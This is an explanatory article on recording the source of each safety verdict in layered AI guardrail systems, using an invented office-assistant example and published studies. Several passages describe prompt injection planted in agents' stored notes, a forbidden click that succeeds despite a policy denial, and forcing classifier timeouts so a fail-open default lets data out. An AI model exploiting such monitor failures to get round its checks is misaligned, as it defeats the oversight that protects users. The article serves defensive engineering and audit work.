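# Recording which component made each safety decision in layered AI systems

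## Where can a safety verdict come from in a layered system?

Developers of AI products usually surround the language model with separate components, called checks, that judge whether a request, a reply or an action is safe enough to go ahead. A check may be a fixed rule that blocks any message containing a credit card number, a small model trained to recognise harmful text, a larger model instructed to act as a judge, or an employee who clicks "approve". For each item, a check returns a verdict, most often allow, block or escalate, and the product writes the outcome to a log. Auditors later count the log entries, and investigators consult them when something has gone wrong.

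Both groups need more than the outcome. An "allow" may come from a model that examined the request, or from surrounding software that let the request through after the model crashed without answering. If the log stores only the word "allow", the two entries are identical. Recording which component made each decision, and by what route, would distinguish them.

Engineers use "guardrail" for a check placed around a model. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, reserves the term "runtime guardrail" for mechanisms that allow, deny, delay, escalate or reshape an action while the system is running. The definition excludes policy documents and after-the-fact audits.

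### Why developers stack several checks

The most obvious reason is speed. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) describes a safety proxy for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as a command line or a mailbox. The proxy's rule stage takes 0.1 milliseconds per action, while the small language model that runs after it takes about 800. For a few tools on a known-safe list, the proxy skips that model to avoid false alarms.

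Saving computation is another reason to run simple checks first. *ElephantBroker* (2026), another design for agents, applies keyword and pattern rules early because they need no model call. A later layer checks for a supervisor's stored approval, and a language model is used only for ambiguous actions that have passed all the checks requiring less computation.

Harms also differ, and a check that catches one kind may miss another. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of Llama Guard, Meta's family of content classifiers, and the command `rm -rf /`, which deletes everything on a computer. Llama Guard's verdict on that command depends on the surrounding text, but the important fact is that nobody can undo the deletion. A simple rule can catch the command, but the same rule would miss a politely worded request for a stranger's home address.

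Developers also hope that one check will catch what another misses. If rules miss 13.4% of dangerous actions, a judge model misses 10.5%, and their errors are independent, both should miss the same action about 1.4% of the time. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested this on labelled agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Rules and one judge together missed 1.3%, close to the prediction. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would have missed 1.1% together if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2% because they tended to fail on the same cases. Nobody adapted the test actions to slip past the checks, so these figures do not apply to a determined attacker.

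If the judge, the second check, crashes on an action and the system returns "allow" anyway, only the rules have checked that action. In Yang's data, the rules alone missed about ten times as much as the rules and judge together.

### One email through the stack

In an invented example, a company's AI office assistant reads employees' mail and documents and can send email for them. Two pieces of software control whether an email leaves. A safety service judges the email and returns a verdict, which makes it the decision point. The mail gateway requests that verdict and then sends or holds the email, which makes it the enforcement point. Both terms come from access control, the branch of computer security that deals with who may open or change what. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) sets out a standard format for messages between decision points and enforcement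 points.

The safety service starts with fixed rules. One blocks any email that contains a card number, and another allows all mail to the company's suppliers. If an email matches a rule, that rule decides the verdict and no model checks the email. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026), a safety system for small language models, uses a similar order of precedence. It immediately admits any request that matches a list of harmless patterns, even if another input check would have blocked it.

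A stale rule is a rule, threshold or policy version that still applies after the policy or model it was made for has changed. The supplier rule becomes stale when the company forbids employees to email price lists to suppliers and nobody edits the rule. Anthropic faced this problem with its coding agent, Claude Code. Users had written blanket rules, such as one that allows every shell command, for a mode in which a person approved the remaining actions. Anthropic then added "auto mode", in which a classifier takes over the approvals, and the old rules would have let the most dangerous commands run without the classifier checking them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the software now drops such rules when a user enters auto mode, though Anthropic concedes that any list of them will be incomplete.

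If no rule matches, the safety service looks for an earlier verdict on the same or nearly the same text. If it finds one, it reuses that cached verdict, which saves a model call. For example, the service might approve this week's company newsletter because the classifier cleared last week's nearly identical issue.

The classifier, a small model, then gives the email a risk score. The safety service waits at most 300 milliseconds for it. The service allows the email if the score is low, blocks it if the score is high, and consults a judge model if the score is in between. The judge is larger and slower, and reads the whole correspondence. Anthropic built Claude Code's classifier on a related plan. A fast yes-or-no filter wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a second pass, with written reasoning, re-examines only the flagged actions and reduces that figure to 0.4%. The second pass also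 lets more of the dangerous actions through, with 17% missed in a set of 52 real cases, against 6.6% for the filter alone.

When the judge model returns "escalate", the email waits for a manager, unless the manager has decided such cases in advance. For example, a note on file that payroll figures may always go to the outside accountants is a standing approval, and the safety service applies it without asking anyone. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had created a similar rule, allowing some shell commands, by June 2026. Even when a person answers live, they may not be paying much attention. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and when the company showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command during a coding session, only 13.6% stopped it.

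The effective decision is what the system finally does. It can differ from the verdict of any one check. For the payroll email, the judge model returned "escalate", the standing approval supplied "allow", and the effective decision was to send.

### When a check does not answer

Sometimes the classifier returns nothing within the 300 milliseconds. The safety service must still send the gateway a verdict, so its developers chose one in advance, called a failure default. It also applies when a check crashes or returns something unreadable. The assistant's default is fail-open, meaning the email is sent, because the company did not want a slow classifier to stop the office's mail. A fail-closed default would keep the email in the outbox. "Fallback" is a broader term for any substitute for the intended check, including a simpler check or an older verdict.

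The invented assistant has an ordinary default. Microsoft's preview documentation for Copilot Studio, a product for building business agents, describes how an organisation can connect an outside security service that the agent consults before it uses a tool. The service has one second to reply. If the reply is late or an error occurs, the default setting is "Allow the agent to respond", which an administrator can change to "Block the query". When Microsoft announced the feature in 2025, it wrote that without a timely response the agent "assumes approval and continues". CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the manual for one security service that plugs into this interface, confirms the one-second limit and the choice between allow and block. Under the default setting, the person using the agent can't tell an approval from a timeout, because the action proceeds without any visible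 sign in both cases.

The access-control standard (Gazitt et al.) takes the opposite default. Its decisions are either true or false, with no third value for "could not evaluate". If one evaluation in a batch fails, the decision point may return false for it, with or without a reason. Some refusals are therefore errors, which can be confused with real refusals.

### Five log lines

Here is part of the assistant's log from one morning.

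```
09:14:02  send_email  invoice to client              allow
09:14:07  send_email  weekly newsletter              allow
09:14:11  send_email  price list to supplier         allow
09:14:15  send_email  payroll figures to accountants allow
09:14:20  send_email  customer file to new address   allow
```

The classifier scored the invoice email as low risk. It did not check the newsletter, because the cache supplied last week's verdict. The price list went out under the supplier rule, which the new pricing policy should have ended. The judge model escalated the payroll figures for a human decision, but the system applied a standing approval from the previous spring instead of asking the manager. The classifier was busy when the customer file arrived and did not respond within 300 milliseconds, so the safety service returned its default verdict.

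The five log lines therefore differ in the evidence behind them. A model whose error rate the company can measure examined the invoice email itself. The newsletter verdict rests on evidence about a different email, which applies only as far as the two are alike. The price list verdict rests on somebody's earlier judgment about suppliers in general, made under a policy that has since changed. The payroll verdict rests on a manager's trust in that type of message, and the log omits the judge model's uncertain assessment of this one. No evidence supports the verdict on the customer file. An auditor who reported from these lines that the safety checks had examined and cleared all five emails would be wrong, and could not tell which emails the report was wrong about, because every line records the same word.

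A log could prevent this by storing a decision source with each verdict, meaning the component and route that produced it. In the assistant, the possible sources are a live evaluation by the classifier or the judge model, a cached verdict, a rule, a standing approval, a person, and a failure default. Some real logs record part of this information. Zhou and colleagues log passed requests as well as blocked ones because letting a request continue is also a decision. Their sample record of a block includes the rule that fired, while their sample record of a pass has an empty rule field but keeps intermediate results, including a "safe" verdict from the moderation stage. The elapsed times, 0 milliseconds for the block and 917 for the pass, are another clue to what ran.

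Claude Code attaches a source label to each permission decision, but one label can cover several sources. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, "config" covers saved rules, the active permission mode, approvals from earlier in the session, and a permission prompt that failed.

### Decision provenance

Decision provenance is the information that lets a reader trace a decision to the components, inputs and versions behind it. The term comes from accountability research that predates guardrails for language models. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) borrowed the idea from scientific computing, where researchers record where data came from and how it was processed so that others can reproduce the work. The paper proposed applying the same methods to automated decisions. It defines decision provenance as the use of provenance methods to expose "decision pipelines",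 which consist of the chains of inputs to a decision, the nature of the decision, and its effects.

Singh and colleagues wanted to make it easier to establish who is responsible for an event and who should explain it. They observed that most technical work on the subject looked inside the algorithm, but they were more concerned with the connections between systems, which often belong to different organisations. A faulty sensor can set off a chain of bad decisions, and the people at the end of the chain may be unable to see where it began. In one of their examples, a model's inference goes into a database, another process later retrieves it, and a second model acts on it. A cached safety verdict travels in much the same way. They also noted that such records can clear an operator who acted properly, as well as expose one who did not.

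The later *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) explicitly includes the components that data moves through, the system configuration and the state of the workflow. A safety log following this approach would record which check ran, in which version and under which settings. Koch similarly says a third party should be able to determine afterward which guardrail policy fired, whether the guardrail actually ran, and which person or service owned the decision.

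*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers trace the behaviour of AI agents, adds a distinction between what influences a decision and what supports it. For instance, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. Similarly, the timeout in the assistant's log completely explains why the customer file left the company, but gives no reason to believe that sending it was safe.

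## When several checks act, which one made the decision?

The decision about the customer file in the morning log came from a single source, the timeout default, but most outgoing emails go through several checks. A log field that names only one check can be accurate for a blocked email but misleading for one that was sent.

In the office assistant, one check is enough to block an email, so an email that contains a card number stays in the outbox regardless of the classifier's score. The invoice to the client could be sent only because the card-number rule found nothing and the classifier also gave the text a low score. If the log had a "decided by" field, "card-number rule" would fully explain the blocked email, but "classifier" would omit the rule's part in letting the invoice through. If the invoice turned out to contain a card number in an unusual format, an investigator who trusted the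 field would examine the classifier and overlook the rule that had missed the number.

If any check can block an item, the system blocks it when at least one check returns "block", so it allows the item only when every check lets it pass.

### Would the outcome differ without this check?

Courts often decide whether something caused an outcome by asking whether the outcome would have occurred without it. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) extends this "but-for" test into a theory of actual causation, which concerns the causes of one particular event rather than of events in general.

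*Mathematical Explanations* (2024) applies such a definition to two versions of a forest fire. In one, the fire needs both a lightning strike and a dropped match. Each is a cause, because the forest would have survived if either had been missing. Likewise, every check that let the invoice pass is a cause of its leaving.

In the other version, lightning or the match alone would have burned the forest. The but-for test fails here because if either one were removed, the other would still have started the fire. The same happens if the assistant runs the card-number rule and the classifier side by side and both return "block". Removing just one check would not have let the email through, even though these two checks were all that blocked it.

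Theories of causation repair this in different ways. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the two checks together are the cause, and each check is "part of a cause". An older version of the definition, explained in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), counts each check as a cause in its own right because it tests each one in a situation where the other is absent. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) adds degrees of responsibility, so each voter is less responsible for an 11–0 election win than for a 6–5 win. For two factors that would each have been enough, *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) finds one joint cause and assigns each factor a responsibility of one half.

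Halpern concedes that he knows of no convincing way to prove a definition "right", and can only show that it is useful. Whoever designs a log does not have to choose among these definitions. Applying any of them requires knowing what each check returned, which the log will show if it stores both blocks instead of only one name.

### Checks that never ran

The assistant actually runs its checks one after another, so when the card-number rule fires, the classifier never sees the email. Halpern discusses a well-known puzzle with this structure, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's aim is just as good, and the bottle would have broken even if she hadn't thrown. The but-for test therefore fails to identify Suzy's throw as a cause.

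Halpern's solution is to remove the suspected cause while holding other facts as they actually were. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. With that fact held fixed, the bottle survives if Suzy does not throw, so her throw was a cause. Likewise, the classifier in the assistant did not block the email. With that fact held fixed, the email is sent if the rule does not fire, so the rule caused the block, and a "decided by" field that names the rule is correct.

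The field still doesn't show what the classifier would have returned. That matters to anyone who counts blocks per check, because a check late in the order gets few chances to block. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) reports a large effect of this kind in a defence for systems where several language models pass messages to one another. The defence places a filter, or gate, at each handoff to compare the text with a fixed list of attack phrases. In one test, the attacker planted instructions in the system's stored notes. The gate on those notes blocked all 30 attacks when the models were Qwen or Llama, run locally, but only 2 of 30 when the model was GPT-5 on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The gate applies the same rule to the same text whichever model is in use, but on GPT-5, Azure's own filter or the model had often stopped the attack before the gate could act. The gate's block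 count on GPT-5 therefore understates how well it detects these attacks.

A log can avoid part of this confusion by recording "not run" for a skipped check instead of leaving a blank, which a reader could take for a pass.

### What "without this check" means

A developer who can rerun the system can try to measure a check's role by switching it off and counting the decisions that change, but the count depends heavily on what "off" means. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) tested this in *Deletion Is Not Substitution* on BARBICAN, their research group's gateway for screening what passes between a language model and its tools. Its early stages decide the clear cases and send borderline inputs to a classifier called the arbitrator, which received 7,453 of the 25,000 prompts in one test.

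The researchers switched the arbitrator off in three ways:

| What happens to the borderline inputs | Decisions that change |
|---|---|
| The gateway treats them as allowed, and later checks apply | 674 |
| They stay unresolved, and the fail-closed default applies | 135 |
| The gateway uses its own fallback, which treats a missing arbitrator as a "malicious" verdict | 12 |

The arbitrator's absence affected the system more than even the figure of 674 suggests. A later step blocked 6,767 of the 7,453 inputs again, so other checks hid most of the change.

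In a more precise test, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş then left the arbitrator in place but overwrote its verdict with a constant, so the routing and defaults stayed the same. Forcing "malicious" every time changed 12 decisions, and forcing "benign" every time changed 140. The arbitrator's verdicts could therefore affect at most 152 decisions. In the normal run, it returned "malicious" for 6,111 inputs, and the gateway blocked all of them. A "decided by" field would plausibly have attributed all 6,111 blocks to the arbitrator, but only 140 depended on its verdict.

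The arbitrator also returned "benign" for 1,342 inputs, but the gateway blocked 1,330 of those anyway because its release rules require more than a benign verdict. Nearly all of them were attacks, so most of the blocks were correct. But a log that listed the arbitrator as the source of these blocks would record the opposite of its verdict.

BARBICAN is an extreme case because 97% of the inputs that reach its arbitrator are attacks and its release rules are strict. The researchers also simulated a similar system from public classifiers. When about half the borderline inputs were attacks and the release rule was generous, switching the classifier off and overwriting its verdict gave results of similar size. Developers cannot know in advance which kind of system they have, so they have good reason to try the overwriting test as well.

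### When one verdict replaces another

The contrast between blocks and allows holds only when any check can block an action on its own. Suppose the classifier blocks an email sending a contract to a client, but the safety service then finds the client's address on an allowlist and lets the email go. The allowlist entry is the one decisive source of this allow, because without it the email would not have been sent. The contrast therefore depends on the combining rule, the part of the system that turns several verdicts into one. But a record that named only the allowlist would omit that the classifier had blocked the email, which is probably what an investigator would most want to know.

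Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a published recipe for developers, covers an override in the other direction. A language model labels a user's message "safe", "review" or "block", and fixed rules then raise the label to "block" if they find a banned keyword, a phone number or an email address. In the recipe's example, the model labels a promotional message "safe", but the rules change the label to "block" because the message contains an email address. The resulting record is far better than one that stores only the final label, because it sets a field named `overridden_by_hard_rule` to true and keeps the model's label and reasoning in brackets after the rule's explanation.

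The recipe's code still loses some information. If the model returns "block", the function ends before checking the rules, so a false value in the override field can mean either that no rule matched or that the rules were never checked. A team that wanted to replace the model could not tell from these records how many of the model's blocks the rules would have made on their own. The code also overwrites the model's confidence score with the rule's and stores the model's label in free text, where it is awkward to count.

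A single model can also contain a combining rule. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small guard model that performs several tasks on a text at once. For a user's prompt, it predicts whether the text is safe, which of 14 kinds of harm it involves, and which of 11 jailbreak strategies it uses to try to talk a model out of its safety training. The final verdict is "unsafe" if the safety task returns "unsafe" or the harm task returns anything but "benign". Developers can add the jailbreak task to the rule in the same way. These additional tasks can change a verdict only from "safe" to "unsafe", with one exception for responses, where a detected refusal changes the verdict to "safe".

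Zaratiana and colleagues measured how much the choice of rule matters by applying different rules to the same model's outputs. They used the F1 score, which falls when a classifier misses harmful prompts or raises false alarms. On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly harmful prompts, the score rose from 93.4 with the safety task alone to 98.7 with all three tasks. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, it fell from 73.0 to 66.9 because the extra tasks raised more false alarms. The default rule combines the safety and harm tasks but not the jailbreak task. An "unsafe" result from this model is therefore hard to interpret unless the log also records which rule was used.

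### A denial that stops nothing

A verdict can also have no effect. Skyvern, an open-source agent that operates a web browser, has a policy engine that judges the agent's actions. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 40 such systems, tested whether an attacker could get Skyvern to make a forbidden click. The policy engine denied the click in every run, but the code that carries out clicks never reads the engine's verdict, and the attack succeeded in four runs out of five.

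The decision point returned "deny", and the enforcement point went ahead anyway. The policy engine clearly fails the but-for test, since deleting it would have changed nothing. However, its log would show a denial each time, and an auditor could easily report those denials as prevented attacks.

Some developers first run a new check in a monitoring mode, in which the system records the verdict but does not act on it. This lets them find out how many false alarms the check would raise before they let it block real users. The recorded denials are useful as long as each record states the mode. Where a check is supposed to block, Weng and colleagues advise developers to "honor every verdict".

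### When every gate passes and the model refuses

The model that the checks surround can also stop an attack, by refusing or ignoring the malicious instruction. In one of ChannelGuard's tests, the attacker worked the instruction into a story in the stored notes. With Llama, the memory gate blocked none of the 30 attacks, yet none succeeded. None had succeeded without the gates either, and Hossain and colleagues conclude that Llama itself rejected them. A log that lists only the gates would show that they passed the notes and that the outcome was safe. A reader would naturally infer that the gates had correctly judged the notes harmless, when they had in fact missed all 30 attacks.

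Refusals are especially easy to credit to the wrong component, because the user sees a polite "no" whether a guard or the model refused. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found a simple way to separate the two. When their guard blocks a request, it returns a fixed sentence and the model never receives the request. An evaluator can count exact copies of that sentence as the guard's blocks and treat the other refusals as the model's. They tested two guards in front of the same model, each with 100 harmful requests. With the first guard, the system refused all 100, and 99 of those refusals came from the guard. With the second, the system refused 91, none of which came from the guard. The paper notes that these counts don't measure how much harm each component prevented, because when the guard blocks a request, nobody learns whether the model would have refused it too.

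The model is often credited by elimination. Hossain and colleagues assigned each run to the first class it matched on an ordered list: a successful attack, a block by any gate, a block by the cloud provider's filter, and so on. Their main results credit the model with every run that matched none of those three classes, including runs in which a separate verifier model had flagged the output. If a gate and the provider's filter had both acted in one run, the gate would get the credit. These choices are reasonable for a summary table, but nobody could undo them using a log that stored only the resulting class.

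### Verdicts, the combining rule and the effective decision

The hard cases become manageable if the log keeps three things apart: what each check returned, how the system combined the verdicts, and what it then did. For the contract to the client, an entry might look like this:

```
10:02:41  send_email  contract to client
          card-number rule   no match
          classifier         block
          judge model        not run
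          client allowlist   allow
          combining rule     allowlist overrides classifier (version 12)
          mail gateway       sent
```

A reader can infer from this entry that the classifier flagged the contract and that it would have stayed in the outbox without the allowlist. The gateway has to write the last line because the safety service has no information on whether the gateway carried out its decision. With Skyvern, a line like that would have exposed the problem immediately.

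No entry can show what the judge model would have returned. The assistant could run every check on every email, but its developers put the checks in order to avoid doing that. Running the skipped checks later on a sample of emails would take less computation and still give an estimate of how often the checks agree.

### Does the source matter if the outcome is right?

People who use the assistant may reasonably object, about a single email, that they care whether it is sent, not which component allowed it. Zhang and colleagues accept that a system may be safe even if its guard contributes nothing, because the model refuses.

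Knowing which component stopped an attack matters for later emails, because someone may replace that component. Hossain and colleagues call protection that comes from the model or the cloud provider "borrowed safety". Without ChannelGuard's gates, GPT-5 on Azure resisted all 90 attacks made through tool results and stored notes, and Azure's filter stopped 54 of them. Llama also resisted all 90, with no provider filter. But when the attacker wrote the instruction directly into the user's message, the attack succeeded 33% of the time on GPT-5 and 77% on Llama. That gap is wide, though each rate comes from only 30 attacks. A company that compared only the first set of results might switch from GPT-5 to Llama and expect no change.

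Users also depend on someone being able to correct wrong decisions. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş replaced BARBICAN's arbitrator with Prompt Guard 2, a much stronger classifier. It correctly labelled 202 harmless borderline inputs as benign, but the gateway released none of them. The replacement changed 16 of 25,000 decisions. When they used the same classifier in an earlier stage, which decides what reaches the arbitrator, it changed 1,015 decisions, and the gateway caught more attacks with fewer false alarms. If a team had received complaints about blocked requests and replaced the arbitrator because the log named it, the change would have done almost nothing for the people who complained.

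## How does a failed check come to be logged as a real verdict?

The classifier never judged the customer file in the morning log, yet the log holds an "allow" for it that looks like the other four. A few lines of ordinary code, usually in the function that calls the model, substitute "allow" for the missing verdict.

### Where the error disappears

Here is that function for the office assistant, simplified to leave out the judge model:

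```
function classify(email):
    try:
        reply = ask_model(email, time_limit = 300 ms)
        score = read_number(reply)
        if score > 0.8: return "block"
        return "allow"
    on any error:
        return "allow"
```

The safety service calls this function, which can return only "allow" or "block". For the customer file, `ask_model` stops with a timeout error, and the program jumps to the last two lines. At that point the program still has everything an investigator would want: the fact that an error occurred, the kind of error, and the email concerned. But the developer had to choose one of the two words to return, so the safety service receives no information about the error.

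The safety service receives "allow", finds no rule against sending the email, and passes "allow" to the mail gateway, which sends it. Neither of these later components has a bug, because each received a valid verdict and handled it correctly. Changing the last line to "block" would have kept the file in the office, but the record still would not have shown that the check failed.

A failure can also turn into a verdict without any error. Weng and colleagues found an example in STORM, a research system that writes encyclopedia-style articles. STORM first has a language model judge whether the user's topic is appropriate. The prompt requires "Yes." or "No." with a reason, but the code tests only whether the reply begins with "No". Any other reply approves the topic, including a lowercase "no", a garbled reply, or a refusal to discuss the subject. If an error occurs during the request, such as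 a lost connection, the same function shows the user a message that the input is inappropriate.

### Gemini CLI's policy enforcer

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, has an optional policy enforcer meant to stop the agent from using its tools in ways the user didn't intend. Before a tool runs, the enforcer sends the proposed action and a security policy to a language model, which must reply with allow, deny or ask the user.

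Weng and colleagues traced what happens to the model's reply. The enforcer returns ALLOW if the reply is empty, if the code cannot parse it, or if the request to the model fails. If no policy exists for the tool, the model judges the action against an empty policy. Five of the function's six return paths allow the action, and only a reply that parses can lead to a denial.

Gemini CLI has two guards that block an action when a checker throws an error, but they run after the enforcer has already turned the error into an ordinary ALLOW, so neither guard ever fires. The enforcer's error handling for failed requests makes the system less safe, because without it the error would presumably have reached the guards, and they would have blocked the action.

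The enforcer appears to be the checker that Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* describes under the setting `security.enableConseca`, which uses a language model to generate and enforce tool policies. It is off by default, so most users never depend on it, and those who do wanted more protection.

It is unclear whether Google has since fixed the enforcer. Weng and colleagues privately reported all 38 defects they had triggered to the maintainers of the affected systems, along with patches. The enforcer's defect was probably not among them, because the researchers had screened out defects that only a non-default setting can reach. Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists no repair to the enforcer from version 0.55.1 in August through version 0.64.0 on 14 October. Most entries are one-line titles, though, so a fix could have gone in under another description.

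According to the configuration page, a rule can also fail to apply without raising an error. Gemini CLI can connect to outside tool servers, and it names each tool by joining a prefix, the server's name and the tool's name with underscores. The policy engine treats everything between the prefix and the next underscore as the server's name. It would read `mail_server` as `mail`, so a rule forbidding tools from `mail_server` would not match. Google advises users to avoid underscores in server names because they can make security policies "fail silently". In a log, a rule that failed to match for this reason would look like one that correctly did not apply.

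### How common is the pattern?

Gemini CLI and STORM are two of the 40 popular open-source agents in the study, each with over 5,000 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site. The 40 agents contain 496 call sites, places where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply. Weng and colleagues wanted to know which safeguards each call site needs and which of them it has. Reading the code shows which safeguards are present but not which are needed, because a missing safeguard leaves no trace in the code, and an analyst who has just read the code tends to overlook what it omits.

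To get around this, the researchers divided the work among four language-model agents and restricted the information each received. The first read the code and described what the call had to achieve, without mentioning how the program did it. The second was given only that description and worked out the constraints the call would need, which the paper calls the expected contract. The third, which was not given the expected contract, listed the constraints the code enforces, and the fourth compared the two lists. Human reviewers made 17,428 judgments on the agents' work. Those who reviewed the expected contracts did not see the code either.

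The code fell short on 63% of the 2,699 expected constraints. Weng and colleagues grouped nearly all of these gaps into ten patterns. One is "fail-open handling", in which the program responds to an invalid reply with a default or passes a failure on as a normal result. It accounts for 146 gaps across 30 of the 40 systems. It was especially common among the worst mismatches, where the code permits what the constraint forbids, and accounted for 57 of those 130.

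These numbers are better evidence of programming habits than of danger. Not all of the 146 gaps are in safety checks. In JARVIS, one of the paper's examples, which passes tasks to other AI models, a reply without a "yes" simply means that no tool runs. Only 23 of the gaps were exploitable, either by an attacker or through a model's own mistake, and in only one of those was the missing constraint itself on the path to harm. However, the gaps were screened for damage, and a default that does no damage can still log a verdict that no check reached. The screening also left out features that are off by default, including Gemini CLI's enforcer.

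Most software works better if it keeps running after a small fault. Among the safeguards that the systems apply after a model replies, Weng and colleagues counted 557 that extract or tidy the reply and 479 that handle errors or retry, but only 114 that test whether a value lies in an allowed set or range. If a developer writes a safety check in the same style, it keeps running after an error by returning "allow".

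The researchers studied each system at one point in its history, and commercial products with closed code may differ.

### Blocks that no model decided

Fail-closed defaults hide failures in the same way, although people may notice sooner because their work stops. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a filter that checks a developer's prompt for passwords, personal data and confidential business information before the prompt reaches a coding agent. A language model compares the prompt with a written policy and returns ALLOW, BLOCK or REVIEW. The filter also blocks the prompt if the model takes longer than ten seconds, if the connection fails, or if the reply is not valid JSON (the required data format) or contains an unknown decision.

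A developer whose harmless prompt hits a network fault therefore gets the same BLOCK as one who pasted a live password. The model's reply has one field for the decision and one for the categories of sensitive material, and Park and colleagues don't describe a separate label for blocks caused by a failure. They expect the output to feed logs and statistics on policy violations. Unless the surrounding software adds a label, those statistics would count a network fault as a violation.

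In the researchers' test, 93 of 927 replies (about 10%) were not valid JSON. They used a more lenient fallback parser on these, but under the fail-closed rule as the paper states it, PolicyGuard would have blocked all 93 prompts, whatever they contained.

Sometimes software replaces the original error with one that signals a block. *Fail-Closed Enforcement*, the documentation for CapFence, a small project that controls agents' tool use, describes an adapter that catches the exception raised by a policy error and raises a different one, `AgentActionBlocked`. Any log that keeps only the second exception's name records a block instead of an error.

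Gemini CLI does a milder version of this. According to Google's *Policy engine*, a rule can require the agent to ask the user before it acts, but when the program runs without a user present, it treats that rule as a denial. Refusing is sensible, since nobody is there to ask. But a log that stored only "deny" would make it look as if a rule had forbidden the action, when the rule had left the choice to the user.

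### Should a failed check let the item through?

Discussions of failure defaults often merge the question of which default is right with the question of whether anyone can see afterwards that the system used it. Weng and colleagues, for example, advise developers to fail closed on every path. If Google followed that advice, the enforcer would stop the action when the model was unreachable, but the log might contain a "deny" that no model had returned.

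The case for failing open by default is stronger than its reputation among security researchers suggests, and it rests mainly on availability. Lumen, a monitoring product from the security company Wazuh, lets an interaction with an AI tool proceed if detection fails or a verdict is late. The stated aim is that Lumen "never becomes an outage" for the people who use the tool. Lumen's policies don't offer a fail-closed setting, though one plugin does.

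Suppose the office assistant handles 10,000 emails a day, one in 1,000 is harmful, and the classifier fails on 1% of them. A fail-closed default would hold 100 emails a day. If failures are unrelated to an email's content, only one held email every ten days would be harmful, and the company would hold 999 harmless ones to stop it. The card-number rule, which still works, might have caught that one anyway. Holding an email can also do harm, for example if it warns a client about a stolen password. And people have good reason to switch off a check that stops the office's mail whenever it is down.

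The weak point is the assumption that failures are unrelated to content. Someone trying to smuggle out the customer file could attach a document so long that the classifier always exceeds its 300-millisecond limit. Under a fail-open default, causing a timeout would get the email through just as fooling the classifier would, and is probably easier. Far more than one in 1,000 of the emails the classifier failed on would then be harmful.

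Park and colleagues give a different reason for failing closed, which is that one mistake does more harm than the other. Nobody can take back a password once it has left the company, whereas a wrongly blocked developer is only inconvenienced. This reasoning is convincing for passwords but less so for a check on rude language, where a missed message does little lasting damage. The better default depends on whether the action can be undone, how often the check fails, and whether an outsider can make it fail. For email, the safety service could also hold the message and try the classifier again a minute later, but that delay would be too long for a live chat.

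Whichever default the company prefers, these arguments don't justify hiding when it was used. Labelling the customer file "allowed by default after a timeout" would not have delayed it. The argument for fail-open depends on such labels, because if failures are logged as verdicts, the company cannot tell whether its classifier fails on 1% of emails or 20%.

### Separate settings for separate failures

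DefenseClaw, a security layer from Cisco for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, runs a small script inside the agent that sends each prompt or tool call to a checking service. Cisco's *Fail modes* describes two settings for when this check fails. One applies when the script cannot reach the service, and the other applies when the service returns something unusable, such as malformed data or a reply with no action in it. Both settings are fail-open by default, and changing one does not affect the other.

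Cisco's reason for the split is that the two failures usually have different causes. A service that doesn't respond may only be restarting, and Cisco considers it worse to disable a developer's tools for that than to miss a few inspections. An unusable reply more likely means that someone has configured the service wrongly, and a block would make the problem impossible to ignore. Even so, Cisco recommends the strict settings only for some deployments:

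| Deployment | Unusable reply | Unreachable service |
|---|---|---|
| Developer laptops, build servers, best-effort production | allow | allow |
| Strict production for a single customer | block | allow |
| Regulated service with several customers | block | block |

DefenseClaw also makes its defaults partly visible. When it lets an action through after an unusable reply, it prints a warning and adds an entry to a file reserved for such failures. When it cannot reach the service, it prints a warning, which under the strict setting includes the explanation that DefenseClaw is blocking because the service was unreachable. An investigator could learn a good deal from this if someone kept the warnings and can match them to the actions.

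The settings are a less reliable guide to what happened. A developer can override the setting for unusable replies in a single terminal window without changing the configuration file. Older installations may also have a `claude_code.fail_mode` field set to "closed", which the scripts ignore. Someone reconstructing an incident from the configuration file could easily conclude that DefenseClaw had blocked every action it could not check, when it had let them all through.

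### A third result

The function at the start of this section lost the error because it had only two words to choose from. The most direct remedy is to give it another one, "inconclusive", for an item that the check did not manage to judge. The last lines of the function then change:

```
    on timeout:
        return "inconclusive", "no reply within 300 ms"
    on unreadable reply:
        return "inconclusive", "reply was not a number"
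```

The function no longer decides what to do about a failure. The safety service looks up the failure default and applies it, and the company can change that default without touching the code that calls the model. The log entry can now hold both facts:

```
09:14:20  send_email  customer file to new address
          classifier         inconclusive (no reply within 300 ms)
          failure default    allow
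          mail gateway       sent
```

Zeph, an open-source AI agent, has a guardrail built in much this way. It uses a language model to look for text meant to manipulate the agent, and returns one of three results: `Safe`, `Flagged` or `Error`. An `Error` includes a message, such as one saying that the check timed out after a certain number of milliseconds. The guardrail counts errors separately from flagged texts, and a separate setting determines whether an error leads to a block.

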